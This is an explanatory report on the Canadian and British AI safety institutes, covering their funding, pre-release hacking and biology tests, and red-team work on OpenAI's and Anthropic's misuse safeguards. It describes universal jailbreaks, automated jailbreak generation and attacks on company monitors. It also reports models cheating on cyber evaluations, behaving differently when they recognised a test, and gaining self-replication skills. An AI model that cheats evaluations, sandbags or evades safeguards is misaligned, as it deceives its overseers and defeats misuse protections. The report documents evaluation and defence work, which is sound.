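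Ministers did not say how long the new money has to last. Canada's Prime Minister described AI for All as a five-year programme. If the institute's share is spread over the same period, its funding would rise by C$10 million a year, to about C$20 million while the old and new budgets overlap. That would be twice the original rate but about a sixth of the British institute's annual budget.

In the strategy, the government also promised to work with frontier AI companies to protect Canadians from cyber and national security threats, and to create a "Trusted AI" certificate to help people find trustworthy products. It assigned neither task to the institute. The British government had already ruled out having its own institute certify systems as safe.

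In July 2026, a month after the institute was given its new evaluation task, its website listed one blog post and no model evaluations of its own. When asked at a conference in September whether AI posed an existential risk, Solomon said that Canada had already taken "a lot of action" and pointed to the institute and its C$50 million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026). The same day, he announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to C$300 million in LawZero, a non-profit founded by Bengio that is trying to build a new kind of AI that is safe by design. Even if Canada pays only half, its share could reach C$150 million, three times the institute's new funding.

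No public evidence shows that the Canadian institute has tested an unreleased model. Neither its website nor the department's long briefing on its work mentions such a test, and in October 2026 Britain and Canada were still only "exploring" coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). A secret test is possible because some of the National Research Council's work may be classified. The institute has an agreement with Cohere that covers safety research and testing. In spring 2026, it gained access to OpenAI's internal "protocols", according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026), but this access let it review procedures, not test a model.

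### Advice on how to report a test

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's first blog post, *What information should AI evaluators share?* (8 July 2026), recommends that evaluators share as much as they safely can when reporting the results of AI tests. At a minimum, they should explain why they ran the test, what they measured and how, which model version and settings they used, and how uncertain the results are. They should also disclose their relationship with the developer.

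The institute's most technical advice is about uncertainty. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, it would probably get a slightly different score on another 100 similar questions. The institute therefore recommends reporting a confidence interval, the range within which such scores would be expected to fall, which in this case is 74% to 89%. For a second model that answers 87 questions correctly, the range is roughly 79% to 92%. The two ranges overlap so much that the gap between the models could easily be luck. If each model had answered about 600 questions and got the same percentages, the gap would be just large enough to pass the usual statistical test.

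The staff also warned about scoring errors. Evaluators often use a second AI model to score the first one's answers because there are too many for people to read. If the second model tends to score partial answers as refusals, the tested model will look safer than it is. People can catch this error by checking a sample of the answers, and evaluators should report the size of that sample.

There are three kinds of information the institute thinks evaluators should be careful about publishing:

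- Questions and answers that could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyber-attack.
- Methods for getting past a model's safeguards, which evaluators can share privately with the developer or a government institute.
- A large share of the test questions, because a developer could train its next model on them and make the test useless.

This advice is sensible but voluntary. The staff did not recommend that evaluators report what the developer did about the findings, so an evaluator could follow all the advice and still leave readers unable to tell whether the test had led to any change.

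### Should Canada have built a testing body instead?

Canada had good reasons to start with research. Much of modern AI came out of its universities, where two of the field's best-known researchers, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, built their careers. Grants let the institute use researchers already working at Canadian universities without outbidding OpenAI for them. Da Mota and Cass-Beggs also pointed out that building the next generation of general-purpose models could cost tens of billions of dollars, so Canada was unlikely to produce the next OpenAI or Anthropic. They thought it could still lead in safety research and in smaller, more reliable systems.

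Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, a critic of the institute who runs the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, told a parliamentary committee in 2026 that most of the leading AI research is now done in Silicon Valley, often by Canadians on very high salaries. But Tessari L'Allié added that Canada was still in a very good position to advance safety research, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #29 for Science and Research*.

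A second argument is that Canada shouldn't pay to repeat tests that Britain already runs. Leading AI companies have pushed for the institutes to work together so that they don't have to submit to tests by all of them. Melika Carroll, Cohere's head of government affairs, told Hemmadi that start-ups spend time and money on testing and that governments could recognise each other's results. But Canada would then depend on Britain's access, which can be interrupted, as it was in autumn 2026. Britain may also have promised a developer not to share what it found.

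Canada also has few frontier developers to test. Cohere is the main one, and in its strategy the government counts it among "only a handful" in the world. Carroll said that start-ups were more likely to take part if the tests covered customers' concerns, such as privacy, security and bias. That is a reasonable request from a company that sells to businesses, but tests limited to those concerns would leave out some of the dangers that da Mota and Cass-Beggs thought the institute should put first, such as people losing control of advanced AI.

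OpenAI and Anthropic work with the British institute even though both are American, so Canada's lack of domestic developers is a weaker argument than it looks. Canada's institute started a year later than the British one and hired fewer specialists, so it had less expertise to offer the companies.

Tessari L'Allié's main complaints were that the institute had "a very small budget", no mandate to monitor autonomous agents and no power to act on what it found. The complaint about agents is only partly fair, since the institute has funded research on their risks and helped to test them, though neither amounts to monitoring the agents that companies release. Australia spends less on its institute, which has A$29.9 million over four years, according to the news agency AAP. Like Canada, Australia has much less access than Britain.

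Speed is probably the more serious objection. Tessari L'Allié noted that research projects often take years and warned that AI could be smarter than humans within 18 months, in which case the findings might arrive too late. Even if that forecast is wrong, a developer can release several models before a three-year project ends. But a good method for detecting fake recordings or measuring dialect bias can be reused on later models, whereas the results of testing a particular model go out of date when the company replaces it. Research can also help the government write better rules. *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, a Government of Canada consultation that followed the strategy, described the institute's research as part of the evidence for safety policy.

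Canada's institute is, however, poorly designed to influence a release that is a few weeks away. The new money could change that. At a generous estimate of C$250,000 per person a year, including overheads, C$10 million would pay for 40 testers for a year, roughly the size of the British institute's technical team six months after it opened. Canada could afford a small testing team without cancelling the research grants, but it would still have to persuade developers to let the team test their models.

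## Testing what a model can do before release

When a developer agrees to early testing, the UK's AI Security Institute gets access through an API rather than a copy of the model. The API lets the institute's software send requests to the model, which runs on the developer's computers. The institute says some of these models are unreleased and some have different safeguards from the version the public will use. Its testers have a limited time to find out the most the model can do.

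The fullest public accounts of this pre-release testing are from late 2024, when the British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested two models. One was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the other was OpenAI's o1, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers. The British and American institutes, then called UK AISI and US AISI, published a technical report on Claude in November (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and another on o1 in December (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

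### From access to report

Neither report specifies how long the testers had access, beyond calling it "a limited period" before release. The British team said it didn't have enough time to assess the upper limit of o1's hacking abilities.

The testers also had an unfinished version of o1, which lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public version and often made mistakes when using software tools. They adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but warned that a version better at using tools might score higher.

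Unlike the developer, testers lack details of a model's training and often can't fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). In June 2024, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the institute had probably had only shallow access to an earlier release, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, because Anthropic had mentioned internal techniques for getting answers without refusals but had not said that the testers could use them. This was a guess, but the concern is reasonable, because a tester can't tell from a refusal to write an attack whether the model is capable of writing one.

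Most of the British hacking tasks are capture-the-flag challenges. The tester hides a string of characters, the flag, on a target system, and the model has to break in and find it. A computer can mark the answer by checking it against the flag. In 2024 the institute had 47 of these tasks. Fifteen came from a public competition, which gave the testers an idea of how well people did on them. Specialists wrote the other 32 in private, which made it less likely that a model had seen the answers in training.

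Experts rated each task by the skill a person would need to complete it. A software engineer with little knowledge of security should be able to complete tasks at the easiest level. The "apprentice" level corresponds to one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity, "practitioner" to three to ten years, and "expert" to a veteran of the field.

To run a task, the testers connect the model to a program that lets it act as an agent. The program sends the model the task, a description of its tools and a record of its steps so far. The model replies with a command, such as one to run a short script. The program runs the command on an isolated virtual computer, adds the output to the record and prompts the model for the next step. This repeats until the model finds the flag or uses up its budget, which was 100 messages in the American hacking tests. Before the real test, staff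 run the agent on separate practice tasks and check the logs for failures unrelated to ability, such as those caused by a confusing prompt.

For most of the 2024 hacking scores, a model got credit for a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, a measure called Pass@10. One success is a reasonable threshold because an attacker can usually see whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't. The British testers also gave Claude hints on some tasks it had failed, to find out how much help it would need from a human partner.

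The two institutes sent their initial findings on both models to the developers before release. The UK government says the British institute's findings also inform its work with national security partners and other countries. The public receives less information, and the British institute, for example, did not publish its biology results for either model.

### The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

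The December report included scores for both models. The first three rows below use Pass@10, and the last two are averages over single attempts.

| Test | Human baseline | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British hacking tasks, easiest level | Software engineer with little security knowledge | 90% | 79% |
| British hacking tasks, apprentice level | One to three years in cybersecurity | 46% | 36% or 46% (the report gives both) |
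| American test of 40 hacking-contest tasks | Fastest human team took from 2 minutes to 25 hours | 35% | 45% |
| British software engineering tasks | Five minutes to an hour of an expert's time | 67% | 50% |
| American test of improving machine-learning models | Best human result counts as 100% | 49% | 48% |

The results were modest, and neither model solved a contest task that had taken the fastest human team longer than 75 minutes. The American testers also gave o1 multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology and compared its results with those of PhD-level scientists. It did about as well as the scientists at reading tables from research papers but worse on the other four sets of questions. It caught up on one of those sets, about planning how to clone DNA, when the testers took its most common answer from 20 tries.

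The scores are also imprecise. With only 13 or 14 apprentice-level tasks, each was worth about seven percentage points. Claude scored 36% on them in the November report and 46% in December, a difference of about one task. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a summary from NIST, the agency that houses the American institute, reported a score of 57% on improving machine-learning models. A month later, the score was 49%. A ten-point gap between two models on tests like these is weak evidence that one is more dangerous.

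### What two years of testing found

The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 recorded much faster progress than the 2024 scores might have suggested. The best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in late 2023 and an average of 50% two years later. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years of experience. On software tasks that take a human expert at least an hour, the success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025.

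In biology, the best models scored well above the experts. On open-ended questions that the institute had designed to be difficult, people with PhDs or similar experience scored 38%, while the best models scored up to 60% higher in relative terms, or about 61%. On questions about fixing failed experiments, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher in relative terms, or a little over 80%.

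Someone who gets good answers from a model might still fail in a laboratory, so the institute also compared two groups of non-experts asked to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for the group with access to frontier models as for the group with only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, this would mean that about 54% of the other group did, not 94%, because odds are the ratio of successes to failures. The institute says that novices have also succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but it has published few details.

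The institute also tested skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet without permission. Scores on these tasks rose from under 5% for the best model of early 2023 to over 60% for two models by summer 2025. The tasks were simplified, and the institute gave no human baseline for them. Models did worst at the later stages, such as keeping control of the computers they had copied themselves to.

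A model that recognises it is being tested could hide what it can do. The institute's staff used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 test transcripts for signs that models were underperforming on purpose. They found none, although in a few cases a model recognised that it was being tested and behaved differently.

Time pressure is a more ordinary reason for a test to miss something. In one experiment, staff spent two weeks improving the software around a leading model and raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points without changing the model. Testers with brief access before a launch may not have two weeks for this.

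The institute did not name the models behind these figures, so readers can see the trend but can't match a worrying score to a particular release and check what the developer did about it.

### The cyber tests of 2026

In 2026 the institute (AISI) published hacking scores for several named models. The first to cause alarm was Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published that April, reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025.

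Mythos was also the first model to finish the institute's simulated 32-step attack, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second simulated network that included industrial control systems because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives its expert-level score as 71.4%, against 68.6% for Mythos, which is a few points below Mythos's April figure. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in two of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published later, in May, put the number at three. Three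 successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%, so the results can't show which model is better at hacking.

In the same May post, the institute reported on a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. It finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial network in three of ten. Anthropic had not changed the model's name, so a reader who knew only the April result would have underestimated the newer version.

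The institute also estimates the length of hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is almost threefold growth in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

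The institute had timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates of how long the rest would take. Just six tasks were as long as eight hours. Mythos solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, so the institute was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models.

As of autumn 2026, the newest model with hacking results on AISI's blog was Kimi K3, from China. The blog reported that AISI and the US centre had found in July that it trailed the leading closed American models. That month AISI also estimated that two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models. The gap for such open-weight models had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Restricting a dangerous closed model may therefore give defenders only about half a year before a similar model is free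 to download.

All these tests were easier than a real attack on a well-run company. The models started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended businesses, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against better-protected ones. It also found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason to read the transcripts as well as the scores.

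### Why cheap tests understate the risk

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers charge by the token. Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model can use on each task, to save money and keep scores comparable. The institute set the cap at 2.5 million for its doubling-time estimates. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* warned that such caps can hide much of what the newest models can do.

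*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, covered up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, including medicine and mathematics. Models solved around 8% of the institute's hacking tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens, and none finished the 32-step attack with a limit below 30 million. When the testers raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly two hours of expert work to 14 hours. More tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see if it succeeds. On a set of medical questions, extra tokens soon stopped helping.

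Criminals could afford a large token budget. In March, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* put the average cost of a hacking run with a 50-million-token cap at around $10, and the maximum below $60. At that average, ten attempts at each of the institute's 95 narrow hacking tasks would cost about $9,500. The institute can easily afford this, so time is probably the tighter limit on its testing before a launch.

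Attackers can also try again. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of attempts at some attack. A tester who tests it once will probably see it fail and may conclude that it can't carry out the attack. But if attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 of them has about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^20). At $10 an attempt, that would cost $200.

Real attempts are often not independent. o1 succeeded in 34.5% of its single attempts at the American contest tasks. If every attempt at every task had independently had that chance of success, the model would have solved almost 99% of the tasks at least once in ten tries. It actually solved 45%. It solved most of those tasks on every attempt and failed the other 55% on all ten. In the extreme case, a 5% success rate could mean that a model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, so an attacker would gain nothing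 by repeating the attempts.

Outside the laboratory, the attempts also affect each other. A company that notices the first attack may block the second, and the developer may close the attacker's account. An attacker can also learn from each failure, or move to a company with weaker defences. So the 64% could be too high or too low, depending on the target.

Repeating short attempts also can't replace one long attempt. If an attack takes 30 million tokens, 20 attempts of 2 million each will all run out before finishing. The institute now tests frontier models at several token budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. It wants evaluators to report how scores rise with the budget, so readers can see whether a model had stopped improving when the test ended.

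### Did the results change any releases?

There seems to be no public case of a developer delaying or restricting a launch because of a capability score from the British institute. Both joint reports in 2024 carried a warning not to take the results as a sign that a model was safe or appropriate to release.

The developers' own documents from 2024 contain little more. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* notes that the joint testing took place as part of the company's effort to work with outside experts. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) mentions the two institutes' tests but leaves out the results. Both documents report only that a test happened, which is weaker evidence than a quoted finding and much weaker than a description of what the company changed because of it.

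The launches of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 suggest that similar scores in British tests don't lead to similar release decisions. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* pointed out that Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, while GPT-5.5 was publicly available. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reported that sceptics cited the similarity between the models as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. The companies could have had good reasons to act differently, since a model with strong safeguards may be safer to release than an equally capable one with weak safeguards.

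The timing isn't evidence of the institute's influence either. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, before the institute published its scores. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks before publishing *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) on 7 May, and the institute published its results about a week after the release. Either company may have received the findings privately beforehand, in which case outsiders can't tell what it did with them.

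The UK government claimed in its factsheet on the Trends Report that the institute's work "helps companies make risk-aware deployment decisions". It gave no example of such a decision, so this remains a claim until a developer confirms one.

OpenAI restricted a later model, GPT-6 Astra, because of its hacking ability, but it cited its own tests. In August 2026 OpenAI said that preliminary evaluations could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI stepped up its testing of safeguards and later said that only a group of testers would initially get Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

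The British scores published up to then could not have shown whether a model had reached that level, because the institute's simulated networks were undefended. The institute has said it will build networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. If a model broke into one of those, its developer would have a much stronger reason to hold back a launch.

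## Testing safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic, and what was fixed

OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that government testers found flaws in their protections against misuse, and that they repaired or rebuilt those protections as a result. Both companies published their accounts on 12 September 2025, OpenAI in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Both accounts cover work with the British institute and with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the US centre), so it is sometimes hard to tell which government's testing led to a fix. By contrast, there seems to be no public case of a British capability score changing a launch.

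### What a safeguard test measures

A safeguard test leaves the model's protections on. Its results can be out of date the next day if the company repairs the flaw the test revealed, whereas a capability score stays roughly valid until the company changes the model.

Testers mostly look for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a method of getting a model to comply with a request it should refuse, and a universal one works across a wide range of such requests. This range matters because making a biological weapon would require answers to many questions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) estimates that an attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months. A universal jailbreak could work for all of those questions, so the attacker might not have to keep finding new methods.

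ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, can browse the web and run programs on a user's behalf. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied safeguards as if it could, as a precaution. The company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added two monitors. A fast classifier flags anything about biology, and a slower reasoning model then determines whether the user may see the answer. Automated systems and human reviewers also look for users who keep making dangerous requests, and ban them.

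OpenAI published success rates for some of these layers. On difficult prompts written by red teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety, the model responded safely 87.9% of the time with its training alone. The classifier caught 96% of biology content, and the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous material in a deliberately hard set of examples. If the layers failed independently, about 2% of the hardest requests would get past all of them (12.1% × (1 − 0.96 × 0.838) ≈ 2.4%). This estimate is rough because each rate comes from a different set of examples.

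The average success rate is also the wrong figure for judging the risk from a skilled attacker, who looks for a single approach that defeats every layer together. It is weak evidence of whether such an approach exists, so testers have to search for one.

### Why developers give testers extra access

OpenAI gave the British institute's testers much more access than customers get. They could use unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the model with some guardrails removed. They could also read OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse and the reasoning its monitor models generate before a decision. OpenAI switched off some protections for them, including the system that bans suspicious accounts.

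Anthropic similarly supplied both governments with models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, documents explaining how the safeguards worked and where they were known to be weak, and live scores from its classifiers.

Government testers get this much access mainly because they have little time. A criminal group can probe a product for months, while testers may have only weeks before a launch. If they can see how the safeguards work, they don't have to spend those weeks guessing. They also need to keep their accounts, because starting again after every ban would leave time for far fewer attempts.

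Testers also compare the answers they extract with those of an unprotected model, because a model may comply with a forbidden request and still give a useless answer. The AI Security Institute says in its Trends Report that its universal jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give.

This access makes the findings harder to interpret. OpenAI pointed out that some of the failures the institute found would have been much harder for a malicious user to discover, so criminals were not necessarily about to exploit each one. A company that grants little access will also tend to have fewer known flaws and may look safer than a more open competitor for that reason alone.

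### Attack, report, repair, retest

The institute tested OpenAI's safeguards in rounds. Its testers attacked a prototype and reported what they found, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, and OpenAI built special test configurations based on earlier results. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open with its government testers during critical phases.

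Retesting is the easiest step to skip and probably the most valuable. A developer can block the exact attack described in a report but leave a close variant open, and its own staff may not notice because they test the fix against the reported example. Testers who are trying to break the safeguard again can better judge whether the fix works.

Repairs can also block legitimate users, which is one reason a developer might resist them. On OpenAI's hard set of examples, about 35% of the reasoning monitor's alarms were false. A stricter monitor would catch more would-be poisoners but also block more vaccine researchers. An outside tester can report the misuse a monitor misses without having to answer to the customers it wrongly blocks.

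### ChatGPT Agent and the seven universal attacks

The British institute began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, first on an older model, o3, with an earlier set of protections. Over four rounds, according to OpenAI, testers found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. American testers had early access too, but OpenAI's wording suggests it was crediting the British team with finding them. OpenAI had patched all seven by the time it published the system card on 17 July.

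By September the number of detailed vulnerability reports had grown to more than a dozen, and they covered GPT-5 as well. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, some to change how it enforced its policies, and others to retrain its classifiers. OpenAI also used a set of the institute's universal jailbreaks to measure whether its monitoring was improving, and it corrected settings in the finished product that had let harmful material through unchecked. Testing the whole product revealed these settings, which a test of the model alone would probably have missed.

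OpenAI did not report how long it took to fix any of the British findings, though the seven patches were in place within about two months of the start of testing. There is better evidence of retesting, because the testers worked in rounds and attacked systems that OpenAI had already patched. In July, OpenAI promised to send the institute its updated system for further tests, and the work continued through August. In September, OpenAI reported the institute's view that the full set of safeguards had become substantially stronger, but it did not publish a separate result for each patch.

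The safeguards could still be broken at the end, but this took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which can lead to an account ban. If, for example, each warning carried an independent 1% chance of a ban and an attacker triggered 200 while developing a working jailbreak, the attacker would have about an 87% chance of being banned before finishing (1 − 0.99^200). A patient attacker could open more accounts, although OpenAI says it looks for people who do this.

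Some evidence suggests that the bans work. During its own testing, OpenAI sent two days of red teamers' traffic through its normal enforcement process, and its reviewers banned every red teamer active in that period. But these red teamers were making a large number of dangerous requests, and a slower attacker might attract less attention.

OpenAI had other testers who might have found the seven attacks without the institute. Sixteen experts with biosafety-related PhDs made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded the company's thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI patched each of these or decided that its rules allowed the content. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours on the product and found three vulnerabilities, each of which defeated some but not all of the defences. By September, OpenAI put the total for three of its testing campaigns at more than 5,000 hours.

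The institute's testers had more inside information than an ordinary red teamer and started on older, weaker safeguards. FAR.AI may have found less partly because OpenAI had already fixed what the institute had found. The institute's seven universal attacks look like a better result than any of these others and suggest that it found things others would have missed, but the comparison overstates its success.

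The institute helped make these safeguards harder to defeat, but it did not cause OpenAI to build them. OpenAI's own risk policy, the Preparedness Framework, required them once the company decided to treat the product as highly capable in biology.

### The one-day repair

The fastest repair in OpenAI's account followed testing by the US centre, not the British institute. The centre tested the security of ChatGPT Agent after its release and found two new flaws. In certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonated the customer on other websites. For instance, an attacker might have sent email in the customer's name while the agent booked a hotel. The testers' demonstration worked about half the time.

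OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day of the report, but doesn't mention a retest. This case is especially good evidence that outside testing helped, because OpenAI had done its own security testing and still released the product with the flaws in it.

The speed may not be typical. Engineers can often correct a flaw in ordinary software as soon as they find the faulty part, but to correct a weakness in a classifier, they may have to collect new examples, retrain it, and check that it hasn't started to block innocent customers.

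NIST said the two companies had made concrete improvements as a result of research the US centre did in partnership with the British institute. When the US centre signed its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, NIST had already said the centre would suggest safety improvements in close collaboration with the British institute. This partnership doesn't mean the British institute should be credited with the one-day repair.

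### Anthropic's misuse classifiers

Anthropic uses its Constitutional Classifiers to spot and block jailbreaks. The British institute and the US centre each tested several versions before the company deployed them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Both bodies kept testing after deployment, and they found vulnerabilities at both stages.

Anthropic gave five examples of findings from the testing. The first was a set of weaknesses, which it patched. The second was a universal jailbreak that revealed a general fault in the design, so the company "fundamentally" restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack. The third and fourth led to better detection and filtering. The fifth was another universal jailbreak, which Anthropic was still using to improve its defences when it published the account.

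The redesign is the most impressive of these fixes because, unlike a patch for a known attack, it is meant to stop similar attacks that nobody has tried yet. It also takes engineers away from other work, so a company is unlikely to do it merely to please a government. Anthropic said this discovery prompted the change, though it might eventually have rebuilt the system for its own reasons.

Anthropic gave no repair times. It also didn't separate the British findings from the American ones, so the five examples could have come mainly from one government. It kept giving both governments its latest versions, which let them attack the repaired system, but it reported no results from those attacks.

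Anthropic also credited the testers with challenging its assumptions about how much evidence it needed for its claims about risk, how it monitored for misuse after a launch, and how quickly it could respond. The influence of such advice is hard to measure, and Anthropic did not name a procedure it had changed.

The cases at OpenAI and Anthropic all have the highest grade of evidence, an attributed change, but they support different claims about who caused the change and whether it lasted.

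| Case | Who found the flaws | Time to repair | Retest | Grade for the British institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biological safeguards | British institute | Seven attacks patched within about two months of the start of testing | Yes, in rounds; overall result only | Attributed change |
| ChatGPT Agent, product security | US centre | One business day | None reported | None; the credit is American |
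| Anthropic's classifiers | Both, not separated | Not given | Continued access; no results given | Attributed change, shared with the US centre |

### How much harder the safeguards became to break

The best-known measure of progress is the 40-fold difference in jailbreaking time given in the institute's Trends Report, which comes from two tests on biological misuse six months apart. In the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a jailbreak that was already public. In the second, experts needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new jailbreak. The second model was either another company's or a newer one from the same company.

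The AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours, and many would presumably give up. But a well-funded group with one good specialist could spare that time, so the newer safeguards mainly hinder amateurs. The test also measured only whether the model complied, not whether a novice could have understood or used the answers.

Biological misuse is one of the best-defended areas. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Protection varied just as much between companies. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and some dangerous requests were answered without any jailbreak.

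The institute and the security company Gray Swan AI found almost no sign that more capable models have better safeguards. They compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attack, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes improvements in safeguards to the money and effort companies spend on them.

This slightly strengthens the case that the institute had influence. If safeguards don't improve by themselves, someone's work improved them, and the institute lists finding universal jailbreaks and fixing them quickly among the reasons for progress. It was doing that work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. But the companies had also added their own new training methods and monitors, and the institute did not name the two models, so the 40-fold gap can still be treated only as a later change, not as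 a result of the institute's work.

In its press release on these findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government described "huge strides" in safeguards. That is accurate for biology safeguards at the best-defended companies but overstates progress in the rest of the industry.

### Counting vulnerabilities

Ministers and commentators often prefer to cite a total. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with "dozens of vulnerabilities", citing the 2025–26 annual report of the UK science department (DSIT). The report's performance section on the institute's achievements gives the number of models tested and of technical staff, but no number for vulnerabilities.

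The institute's director gave a similar figure in *Our 2025 year in review*, writing that biosecurity red teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities (Beaumont, 2025). This is compatible with OpenAI's "more than a dozen" reports if most of the other vulnerabilities were in Anthropic's products, or if some reports covered several flaws.

Even an exact count of vulnerabilities would be a poor measure of influence. The fault that made Anthropic redesign its safeguards might count as one vulnerability, the same as a wrong setting that an engineer quickly corrected. A rising total could mean that testers were getting better, products were getting worse, or companies were allowing more access.

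The companies' accounts are more useful because they describe what changed in response to findings. The seven attacks that OpenAI patched also lend some support to Kanishka Narayan's statement to Parliament that companies had dealt with many vulnerabilities before release.

### The record since September 2025

The institute has continued to break safeguards. According to AISI's blog, in February 2026 it introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This makes the time experts need to find a jailbreak a less reliable measure of safety. Once software can do much of the searching, an attacker may need little skill and be limited mainly by the cost of running the software and the risk of a ban. Detecting suspicious accounts then becomes more important relative to the model's refusals.

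In May 2026 the institute also announced an agreement with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing, and in July it described early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of frontier AI companies. The summaries of its blog posts from October 2025 to late October 2026 do not describe any fixes made by developers.

The best evidence of fixes, the September 2025 accounts, covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google or Microsoft. The institute's December 2025 blog post on Google DeepMind was about a research agreement, which may lead to fixes but isn't evidence that any have been made.

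### Can the companies' accounts be trusted?

OpenAI and Anthropic chose which fixes to publicise, and neither listed any advice it had rejected. OpenAI said it had triaged more than a dozen reports but described what only "some" of them led to, so readers can't tell whether every report led to a fix.

There are good reasons to believe what the companies did say. AISI publicly endorsed both accounts in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. It said the accounts showed how governments and companies find and fix vulnerabilities together, and confirmed that it had received non-public tools and details of safeguards. The companies also made unflattering admissions. Anthropic admitted to a fault serious enough to require a redesign, and OpenAI admitted that an attacker could have hijacked a product it had released.

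The endorsement makes an outright invention very unlikely, but it does much less to rule out a flattering selection.

A simple remedy would be for developers to publish how many flaws the institute reported, and how many they had fixed, rejected or left open after 90 days. These numbers would be of almost no use to attackers. Security researchers have long reported flaws in ordinary software, and in September 2025 the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre published work on how far those reporting practices could be adapted to AI safeguards.

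### Repairs and the decision to release

Critics can fairly say that this work does not affect the most important decision, which is whether to release a product, and that testers who can improve a product but never stop its release are in effect unpaid members of the company's security team. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and then GPT-5 while the institute was still testing, and the company's account mentions no delay to either. OpenAI deliberately avoided tying the work to any one launch.

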